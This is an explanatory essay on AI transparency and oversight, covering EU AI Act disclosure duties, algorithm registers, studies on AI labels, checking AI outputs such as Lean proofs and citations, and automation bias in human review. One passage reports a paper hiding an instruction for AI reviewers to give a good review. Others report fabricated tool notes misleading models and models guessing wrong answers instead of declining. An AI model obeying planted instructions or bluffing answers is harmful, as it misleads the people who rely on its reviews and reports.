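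The European Commission has tried to stop organisations from claiming the exception after only a superficial review. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which means at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling doesn't count, nor does having one AI system review another's output while a human tidies the grammar. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the text needs a label again.

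There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Newspaper readers mostly want to know whether the facts are right and who is responsible if they aren't, and a competent editor can check the facts and take responsibility for them. If a newsroom had to label every article in which AI had reworded a paragraph, it might label nearly everything, and readers would soon ignore the labels. The exception also gives publishers a reason to review articles properly.

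The exception to the disclosure rule also gives outlets a reason to claim that they qualify when they don't, and readers cannot easily tell the difference. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), a study of newsrooms in several EU countries, does not accuse any outlet of breaking the rule, because compliance depends on what happened inside the newsroom before publication. Outsiders can't observe that, and the researchers consider tools for detecting AI text too unreliable to use. An article without a label may have been written by a human, fall outside the scope of the rule, qualify for the exception, or break the rule.

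The Commission's guidelines say the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find. According to the Media and Journalism Research Center, the law itself does not appear to require this. For this kind of text, the protection therefore comes almost entirely from human review, which may not catch errors.

### Learning that AI helped to decide

Article 26, as quoted by activeMind.legal, requires deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to inform people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them. Article 50 contains no general duty of this kind. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Employers will also have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The July amendment postponed these duties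 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The AI Act pairs this notice with a right to ask for reasons. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86, so someone who asked for an explanation today might have trouble relying on the article.

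An explanation of an AI-assisted decision matters more than a notice that AI was used. Suppose a benefits office refuses a woman's application because its software has read her monthly income as €2,400 when it is €1,400. If the office tells her only that an AI system assisted the decision, she may assume that the rules have changed or that she was never entitled to the money. If she can find out that her income was the main reason, and what figure the office used, she can send in a payslip. The European consumers' organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who don't know why an algorithm decided against them cannot challenge a wrong or unfair decision.

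Article 86 entitles the woman to an explanation but doesn't oblige the office to reconsider, so she needs some other law or procedure to appeal. She also has to act, which takes time and confidence that many people in her position don't have. If the software misreads the incomes of 3,000 applicants and 200 of them complain successfully, the other 2,800 are no better off unless somebody notices the pattern.

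### Public registers of algorithms

A public register discloses the use of AI to the public at large instead of to the individual dealing with it. The British government has one, built on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Departments publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts with the public directly. The record describes what the tool does, how it fits into the decision, what data it uses and who is responsible for it. There are exemptions, for example where publication would endanger national security.

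A record holds far more information than an Article 50 notice, but far fewer of the people affected will see it. Hardly anyone will look up the passport office's algorithms before applying for a passport. A journalist or a charity might, and could then use the record to ask how often the tool is wrong or request its test results. A notice at the start of a chat doesn't give them enough information to do this.

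A register can do this only for the tools that are in it. The British government made the standard mandatory for its departments in 2024, but in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records across the whole public sector as of January 2025. Departments have published more since. Judging how complete the register is would also require a count of the tools in use, so a tool's absence from the register is not evidence that no such tool exists.

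The EU plans something similar for high-risk systems. Article 26 will require public authorities that use them to comply with registration duties, with the same delay until December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

### What labels do to trust and belief

Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust instead of building it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell consistently across tasks ranging from writing and analysis to art. Students' trust in a professor who disclosed using AI for grading was about 16% lower, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who disclosed using it was about 20% lower.

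It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller, but not absent, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann explain the loss by legitimacy, roughly the sense that a person is doing the job properly. They also found that AI users lost more of other people's trust when a third party exposed them than when they admitted it themselves. Admitting it is therefore the better choice for employees who expect to be found out, but those who expect to get away with it have a reason to keep quiet, so a disclosure rule that nobody can enforce will mostly penalise the honest. In a summary for the University of Arizona, the researchers say they don't know whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

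A label that makes patients trust a leaflet less can protect them if they had trusted it more than it deserved, but it harms them if the leaflet was accurate and they stop following its advice. Patients can't tell from the label which is the case, because it shows where the text came from but not how often such texts are wrong.

Labeling a message as AI-written may also not change how much it persuades people. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned participants to be told that the author was an expert AI model, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author. The messages shifted support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw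 a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they judged the message, or whether they intended to share it.

This result is consistent with the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann measured, since people can think less of a colleague for using AI and still find the colleague's argument convincing. It also isn't obvious that a label should have weakened these messages, because a good argument for paying student athletes is no worse if a machine wrote it. The result is more troubling for regulators who hope that labels will make propaganda less persuasive, although the participants read a single message described as the work of an expert AI model, which is quite different from a feed full of anonymous posts.

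Neither study gave people mistakes to find. *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (2022) comes closer. In its two experiments, which the researchers recount in the Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma*, about 4,000 Americans judged the accuracy of news headlines and were told that either an AI or a human had written each one. People rated the headlines labeled as AI-written less accurate and were more likely to reject them, whether they were true or false. The label made people more suspicious in general, which helps only when most of what they read is wrong.

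A doctor checking an AI scribe's note already knows that software wrote it, so a label would add nothing. The doctor still has to notice a missing allergy in a page of mostly correct text. Experiments on headlines and policy messages offer little reason to expect that knowing about the AI helps with that.

### The right to know

Disclosure can be defended even if it has none of these effects. Someone who confides in a counsellor for months and then discovers that it was a program has a legitimate complaint, even if the advice was excellent, because they would have wanted to decide whether to confide in a machine. The Commission's guidelines mention personal autonomy and human dignity alongside fraud and manipulation. If disclosure protects autonomy and dignity, an experiment that finds no change in people's behaviour doesn't count against it, just as we usually expect doctors to tell patients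 the truth whether or not it helps them recover faster.

At a May 2026 session on AI in government, summarised in Digital Watch's *Trustworthy AI in Public Services* (2026), co-moderator Ayça Dibekoğlu argued that transparency matters only if it enables accountability, equality and access to redress. That seems too strict for the counsellor, where the deception itself is the wrong, but it seems right for a benefits office, which could tell every applicant about its software and still refuse people who qualify.

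Accountability requires disclosure to people other than the person affected. Nele Roekens of Equinet, a network of public bodies that combat discrimination, told the same session that individuals often don't know whether an AI system has affected them, and may lack the means to challenge it even if they suspect harm. They also see only their own case, so an applicant whom a program marked down because of her surname sees the same refusal as other rejected applicants. An equality body that knows about the program can compare thousands of decisions, and Roekens noted that the AI Act will give such bodies access to documentation and the right to trigger testing. Equality bodies can use these powers only if they know that the system exists.

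Disclosure reduces the likelihood of harm most directly when people would otherwise be wrong about who is speaking or whether a video is real. A caller who knows that the voice belongs to a machine won't mistake it for a nurse. When the harm comes from a wrong output, disclosure doesn't immediately reduce the error rate, but it can make the consequences less severe if the person affected can get a reason and a correction in time, as with the €1,000 mistake in the benefits office. It can also make errors rarer later if an outsider finds a pattern and the organisation has to fix the problem.

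A clinic's notice that it uses AI to rank referrals doesn't move any patient up the queue, but it might lead a patients' group to ask for the last 500 rankings. The group might then find that patients who needed an interpreter had waited twice as long as others.

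## When can an AI result be checked, and at what cost?

A result is checkable if someone can establish whether it is correct with the information and time they have, even if nobody has done so. A patients' group that obtains 500 referral rankings can check them only if it also gets the referral letters and finds a doctor willing to read them. If the clinic keeps the letters on file but nobody reads them, the rankings could stay checkable for years without anyone learning whether they are right.

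A supplier can meet the criterion by linking to sources or keeping a log. Whether the buyer's staff follow the links depends largely on how long that takes.

### Six kinds of result

| Result | How someone checks it | What the check establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run the proof through a checking program | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the intended problem |
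| Code with tests | Run the tests | The program behaved as expected in those cases | Cases nobody tested; tests that expect the wrong thing |
| Figure linked to its source page | Open the page and compare | The source contains the figure | Whether the source is right, current and about the same thing |
| Summary | Read it against the original | The statements match the original | Omissions, unless the checker reads the whole original |
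| Forecast | Wait, then score many forecasts together | How often events given a certain probability happened | Whether a single forecast is sound |
| Judgement | Verify the facts behind it and ask a second expert | The facts are right and another expert agrees | Whether both experts are wrong |

Tests take little effort to repeat, so a developer can run thousands of them after every change, but a benefits program could pass them all and still miscalculate for a family whose twins were born on the day the rates changed. Engineers can sometimes go further with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program or chip design meets a precise description. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that French researchers have used it to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

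A single forecast that a patient has a 30% chance of missing an appointment can't be proved right or wrong. The clinic could collect a thousand such forecasts and see whether about 300 of the patients stayed away. But if the receptionist phones everyone with a high predicted risk, more of them will turn up, and the forecasts will look less accurate than they were. For a judgement, such as which of two patients needs the specialist more, there may be no agreed answer to check against. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that even competent engineers may legitimately disagree about whether a piece of work meets its requirement.

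One application can produce several kinds of result. Tan used AI in the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program that generated the part's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses looked favourable too, but there wasn't enough evidence that they would stay the same in a more finely divided model of the part. Tan therefore left the stress criteria to an engineer's judgement instead of counting them as passed.

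### Minutes per document

An AI application saves time only if producing and checking its output takes less time than doing the task unaided. The check itself saves time only if repairing the errors it prevents would take longer.

Suppose the Ontario clinic receives 40-page hospital files, and a nurse needs 30 minutes to summarise each one. (All the figures here are invented.) With a language model, the nurse gets a draft in one minute, but one draft in ten contains a mistake. If the nurse finds the mistake immediately, fixing it takes 5 minutes. If the mistake gets into the patient's record, somebody has to phone the hospital, correct letters and rebook an appointment, which takes 120 minutes.

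When every statement in the draft links to a page of the file, the nurse can compare the statements with those pages in 6 minutes and finds seven out of ten mistakes. Without links, the same comparison takes 15 minutes. Rereading the whole file takes 25 minutes, and the nurse then finds every mistake.

| Average minutes per file | Writing | Checking | Fixing at once | Repairing later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
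| Nurse writes the summary | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| AI draft, no check | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| AI draft, check with links | 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 11 |
| AI draft, same check without links | 1 | 15 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 20 |
| AI draft, nurse rereads the file | 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 0 | 26.5 |

Either comparison prevents about eight minutes of extra repair work per file, so it is worth doing if it takes six minutes but not if it takes fifteen, even though the clinic would still be faster than when the nurse wrote every summary. If the model improved until only one draft in a hundred contained a mistake, the six-minute check would prevent less than a minute of repairs per file, and a busy clinic would probably drop it.

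The table understates the mistakes the nurse makes when writing summaries by hand. It also assumes that two hours of work can correct any error, which isn't true of a missed allergy that puts someone in intensive care. A check that loses time on average can still be worth doing for allergies, drug names and doses. And if the hospital or the patient has to spend the 120 minutes, the clinic saves time by skipping a check that would save time overall.

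Checking a sample takes less time. Tan cites a standard statistical rule that if *n* independent trials produce no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. A nurse who spent 125 hours rereading the files behind 300 drafts and found no errors in the drafts could therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This would hold only for the same version of the model and the same kind of file. Any errors in drafts the nurse hadn't checked would remain uncorrected.

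### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is probably the field where AI results are easiest to check, because a computer can do most of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write a proof as code. A small program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic.

Human referees can't always verify a proof. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the proof as a whole, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express, and Hales began looking for a way to have a computer check it.

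In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code long, too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement. Programmers have written the checker's kernel several times in different languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to affect the others.

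This kind of checking can also be faster than solving the problem. An OpenAI model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Writing and verifying the formal version took another 17 hours (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*). Outsiders can repeat the check. Anthropic published a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself (The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

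### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with code that a computer can check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's own figure, about 42% of the main results. OpenAI warned that some of the results without this code might contain errors.

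OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'*. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. The three withdrawals reflect only errors found within a day. OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but is concerned about the proofs that weren't verified in Lean.

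A mathematician has to check those manuscripts, and few can. Buzzard looked at 30 in number theory, considered only seven relevant and found only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed even by the list of abstracts, which was about 40 pages long. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have let mathematicians start with the results whose logic a computer had already checked.

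### Did they prove the right thing?

Even with a perfect proof checker, people still have to check that the proved statement is the one they intended. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can establish only that somebody has proved the statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write down something complicated and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" when it means something else. Lean would accept a valid proof of that statement.

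Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it relies on, which usually takes far less time than reading the proof. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as coming from an untrusted source. For all proofs from such sources, it recommends writing the statement separately in a trusted environment. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof matches that statement exactly.

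A dispute in physics illustrates this gap. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The company described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. Peter Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties. Running the code again cannot settle this objection, because it concerns what OpenAI proved.

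The Lean code may also differ from the paper it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factored version equals −1. They asked ChatGPT to turn this proof into Lean, and it wrote a correct proof with the right factors instead. The code compiled, but that was no evidence for the original argument.

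Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. The written paper controls one quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five. The chatbot took less than four minutes to find the mismatch once they had pointed it to the right passage. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* calls the problem unlikely to be fatal, since Hansen thinks the code does represent a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even if the theorem holds, a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper still has to check that step.

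### Citations

Lawyers and journalists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could have caught this by looking up the cases. The airline's lawyers tried to find them, as opposing counsel usually will. Many courts have since dealt with similar filings.

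Readers of scientific papers have less reason to look up every reference. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that about one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Retraction Watch also describes an editorial by the editors of an education journal in which at least nine of the 31 references cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written.

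Checking that a source exists may take half a minute, but checking that it supports the sentence citing it takes longer. A lawyer who finds a cited case still has to read it, because the quoted passage may come from the losing side's argument, or the court may have been interpreting a different statute. The lawyer must then check whether a higher court has overturned the decision.

Even a source that says exactly what the AI application reports can mislead, because it may have been retracted. Researchers including Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The underlying model, GPT-4o, is now old, but the difficulty is the same with a newer one, because readers won't see a retraction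 notice unless they open the paper.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest test of news answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was seriously deficient in 31% of the answers, for example because the cited article did not support the claim or the answer named no source, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Companies have since replaced those models, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the study shows that links to news sites are weak evidence that an answer is right.

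### Guessing

Some current models still often guess when they don't know a fact. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

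The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". Astra's 59% is the share of questions it guessed at among those it did not know, not the share of all its answers that were wrong. A model that knew the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guessed on 59% of the other 20 would give about 12 wrong answers. A model that knew only 50 but guessed on 4% of the rest would give two.

The model with fewer correct answers might be the better choice for someone who has to check the results. It would leave 48 questions unanswered, which the person could look up. The other would leave eight unanswered, but its 12 errors would be mixed in with 80 correct answers, so the person would have to check all 92.

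### Things the output leaves out

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the checker has to know what should have been on the page. If an AI scribe writes that a patient takes 50 milligrams of a drug, the doctor can compare that number with the prescription. If the scribe leaves out the patient's remark about chest pain, every sentence in the note may still be accurate. To catch the omission, the doctor would have to remember the remark or listen to the whole recording, which takes as long as the appointment did.

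*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether a narrow task makes models leave out dangerous findings they would otherwise report. Each of the 64 written radiology scenarios included a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as trapped air compressing a lung. When Shin asked for all clinically significant findings, the four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of the scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When the instruction was to report only the nodule, no model mentioned the dangerous finding.

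It is fair to object that the models were only following instructions when the strictest instruction told them not to mention anything else. The objection is less convincing for the work-up, since a radiologist who noticed a collapsing lung while examining a nodule would surely be expected to mention it. Shin points out that people also miss things because of the task they are doing. In an earlier experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla inserted into it.

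Applying the percentages to today's products would need further testing, because Shin generated the scenarios from templates, two language models judged the answers, and stronger models have come out since. Across all seven models in the study, the effect ranged from minimal to complete, and one flagship model reported dangers despite narrow instructions. Still, a hospital could evaluate such an assistant on nodules alone, get excellent scores and miss the problem.

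Shin also tried a second AI process with an open-ended instruction to look for anything important, and it recovered every omitted finding in 24 scenarios. The radiologist then has a second list to read, which adds to the time checking takes.

### AI as the checker

If AI can recover omissions, it may be able to take over other checking too. Software can look up whether thousands of references exist far more cheaply than a person can, but an AI checker has difficulty judging whether what it reads is credible.

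Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to find security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which were fabricated. Falsely assuring a model that the code contained a necessary safeguard lowered its detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that the safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because they tended to make the models look for the safeguard and find it. When Liu and Gao had each note verified in a separate step and showed the model which ones were wrong, one model's accuracy in the cases with false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

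Asking several models the same question is a limited check, because they may agree by making the same mistake. Tan cites research that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. Text given to a model may also be written to manipulate it. One published biomechanics paper contained an instruction telling any AI reviewer to give a good review, hidden in tiny type that matched the colour of a graph. The publisher has since retracted the paper.

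### When explanations help

Suppliers often offer an explanation alongside the answer to help users notice when the answer is wrong. The evidence that this works is mixed. Tan cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. This added to automation bias, the tendency to follow such systems anyway. Liu and Gao summarise other research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

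An AI scribe might justify a diagnosis code with a fluent paragraph about the patient's symptoms. To check the paragraph, the doctor would have to think the case through again, which is the work the scribe was meant to save, so a tired doctor will probably find it persuasive and move on. If each sentence in the note instead linked to the ten seconds of recording it came from, the doctor could play the clip and hear whether the patient had said "fifteen" or "fifty" milligrams.

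The link wouldn't help the doctor notice that the chest pain was left out, because the note has no sentence about it to click on. To make that omission easy to find, the supplier would have to start from the recording and show the doctor which parts of the conversation are missing from the note.

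## Does human approval catch the errors?

A supplier can show the doctor which parts of a conversation are missing from a note, but it can't make the doctor look. Many organisations still count on human approval to catch whatever their other safeguards miss. At the Ontario clinic, the software records that the doctor approved 20 notes on Tuesday. The record looks the same whether they read every line or clicked through all 20 in the last two minutes of the day.

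### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

"Human oversight" can mean that a person approves each output, as the doctor does with the notes. It can also mean that a person watches an application act by itself and can step in, like a receptionist who listens to the clinic's voice agent and takes over a call that is going badly. Or a person may review many results together afterwards, as the patients' group does with its 500 referral rankings.

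These arrangements catch different errors. A doctor can stop a wrong note before it enters the record, but sees one patient at a time and probably wouldn't notice if the scribe made twice as many mistakes with patients who have a strong accent. Someone who compared a thousand notes with their recordings could notice, though too late for some patients. For this reason, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends several layers of oversight. In its hospital examples, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a designer watches for a gradual decline in the model's performance, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining. The paper judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

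Some researchers would not call the doctor's approval oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) adopts a taxonomy in which a person "in the loop" is part of the process, because nothing comes out without them, while a person "on the loop" stands outside the process and can correct it. Someone who must approve every output provides no oversight if they approve as a matter of routine. This is partly a dispute about words, but it does point to a gap at the clinic, where nobody monitors how well the doctor checks the outputs.

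### What a reviewer needs

To catch errors, a reviewer needs time, information, competence, the authority to refuse, and nothing to lose by refusing. If it takes three minutes to read a note properly, 20 notes take an hour, which the clinic has to take from other work. The doctor who saw the patient has the information to judge the note. A colleague who approves it while that doctor is on holiday has only the note, so they can spot an impossible dose but can't tell that the note left out a remark about chest pain.

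Human reviewers often have less authority to overrule software than they appear to. An officer in a benefits office may be able to comment on the software's refusal but not reverse it. Another officer may be allowed to reverse it, but have a manager who counts reversals and asks for a written justification of each one. Agreeing with the software requires no justification, so the officer will soon learn that agreeing is easier.

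Gaube and colleagues warn that when these conditions are missing, people can be responsible for preventing harm without any real ability to do so. The organisation can then blame whoever clicked "approve" for an error that person had no realistic chance of finding.

### How many errors get through

The effect of approval depends on two quantities. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *d* the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers catch. Reviewers miss the remaining share, 1 − *d*, so the share of all outputs that are wrong and still take effect is

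*e*(1 − *d*).

The residual error rate is the share of all notes that are wrong and that doctors fail to catch. If 10% of notes are wrong and doctors catch 80% of those, the rate is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%.

Reviewers also reject some correct outputs. If they reject a share *f* of the correct outputs, the share of all outputs lost this way is (1 − *e*)*f*. The figures below are invented and assume that *f* stays at 5%.

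| Per 1,000 notes | Wrong notes | Share caught | Wrong notes that take effect | Correct notes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewer | 100 | 80% | 20 | 45 |
| Tired reviewer | 100 | 50% | 50 | 45 |
| Somewhat better model, relaxed reviewer | 50 | 50% | 25 | 48 |
| Much better model, alert reviewer | 10 | 80% | 2 | 50 |
| Much better model, inattentive reviewer | 10 | 30% | 7 | 50 |

When tired reviewers catch 50% of errors instead of 80%, the share they miss rises from 20% to 50%, so two and a half times as many wrong notes enter the record. A better model can also make things worse if doctors respond by checking less carefully. If the supplier cuts the number of errors from 100 to 50 but doctors now catch only half of them, 25 wrong notes enter the record instead of 20. If the model makes fewer than 20 errors, patients are better off than before even if nobody checks the notes.

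When errors are rarer, a reviewer's objections are also less likely to be right. With the original model, the alert reviewer rejects 125 notes and is right about 80 of them. With the much better model, the same reviewer rejects about 58 notes and is right about eight. A doctor who finds that about six in seven of their objections were mistaken has good reason to stop objecting.

Whether this matters depends on how much harm a mistaken rejection does. Suppose a wrong note does harm *H* if it takes effect, and rejecting a correct one does harm *R*, for example because the doctor deletes an allergy that the patient really has. Leaving aside the effort of checking, review reduces harm only if *edH* is greater than (1 − *e*)*fR*. When one note in ten is wrong, the alert reviewer reduces harm if *H* is more than about half of *R*. When one in a hundred is wrong, *H* has to be more than six times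 *R*. That is probably true of allergies but may not be true of the wording of a referral letter.

A single value for *d* also hides large differences between kinds of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counted. If 10% of suggestions were wrong, these rates would leave residual error rates of 1.8%, 2.3% and 6.9%.

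Participants also often rejected correct suggestions when the task was hard. To recognise that one suggested figure was correct, they had to know two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly, so most rejected it.

### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers can miss errors because the errors are hard to see, but also because people tend to follow automated systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on this automation bias. In aviation and monitoring tasks, researchers found that people overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. The report finds evidence of the same bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, and adds that its size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable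 people are for the result.

The emissions experiment shows that small details of a procedure can affect its results. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They marked fewer suggestions as wrong and let more errors through than the other half, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no lower. People with a favourable attitude to AI accepted more wrong suggestions than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, perhaps because it was less than a pound or because people were already doing their best.

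These were online workers with no stake in the emissions figures. Radiologists are a harder test because they have years of training. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, each with a suggested rating from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

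Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of those scans wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The figures also compare ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the difficult scans without a suggestion.

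A pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 compared mammogram readers' performance with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted 60 cases unaided, and six weeks later read cases with a commercial AI tool. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, says the readers worked in the British national screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Fourteen cases contained a cancer that the AI failed to mark. The median reader found 71% of those cancers unaided but only 39% with the tool, and eye tracking showed that readers fixated on these scans slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods.

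False alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. Where the AI marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% when they read unaided. Liu and Gao similarly found that false assurances misled language models looking for security flaws, but false alarms did not. Readers can examine a mark on a scan and dismiss it, but they can easily take the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing is there. This suggests that doctors checking a scribe's notes will be better at deleting an invented symptom than at noticing a missing one.

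Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received the unaltered recommendations. These scores average all six cases, so the drop in the three cases with errors was probably larger.

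Other studies are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, which they had no stake in and knew little about. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. The mammography experiments show that experts can have the bias too, but they included far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate in daily use. It's unclear which way this distorts the results, because frequent errors may make readers more suspicious than they would be at work, where the AI could be right for weeks before it misses something.

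### Green's argument

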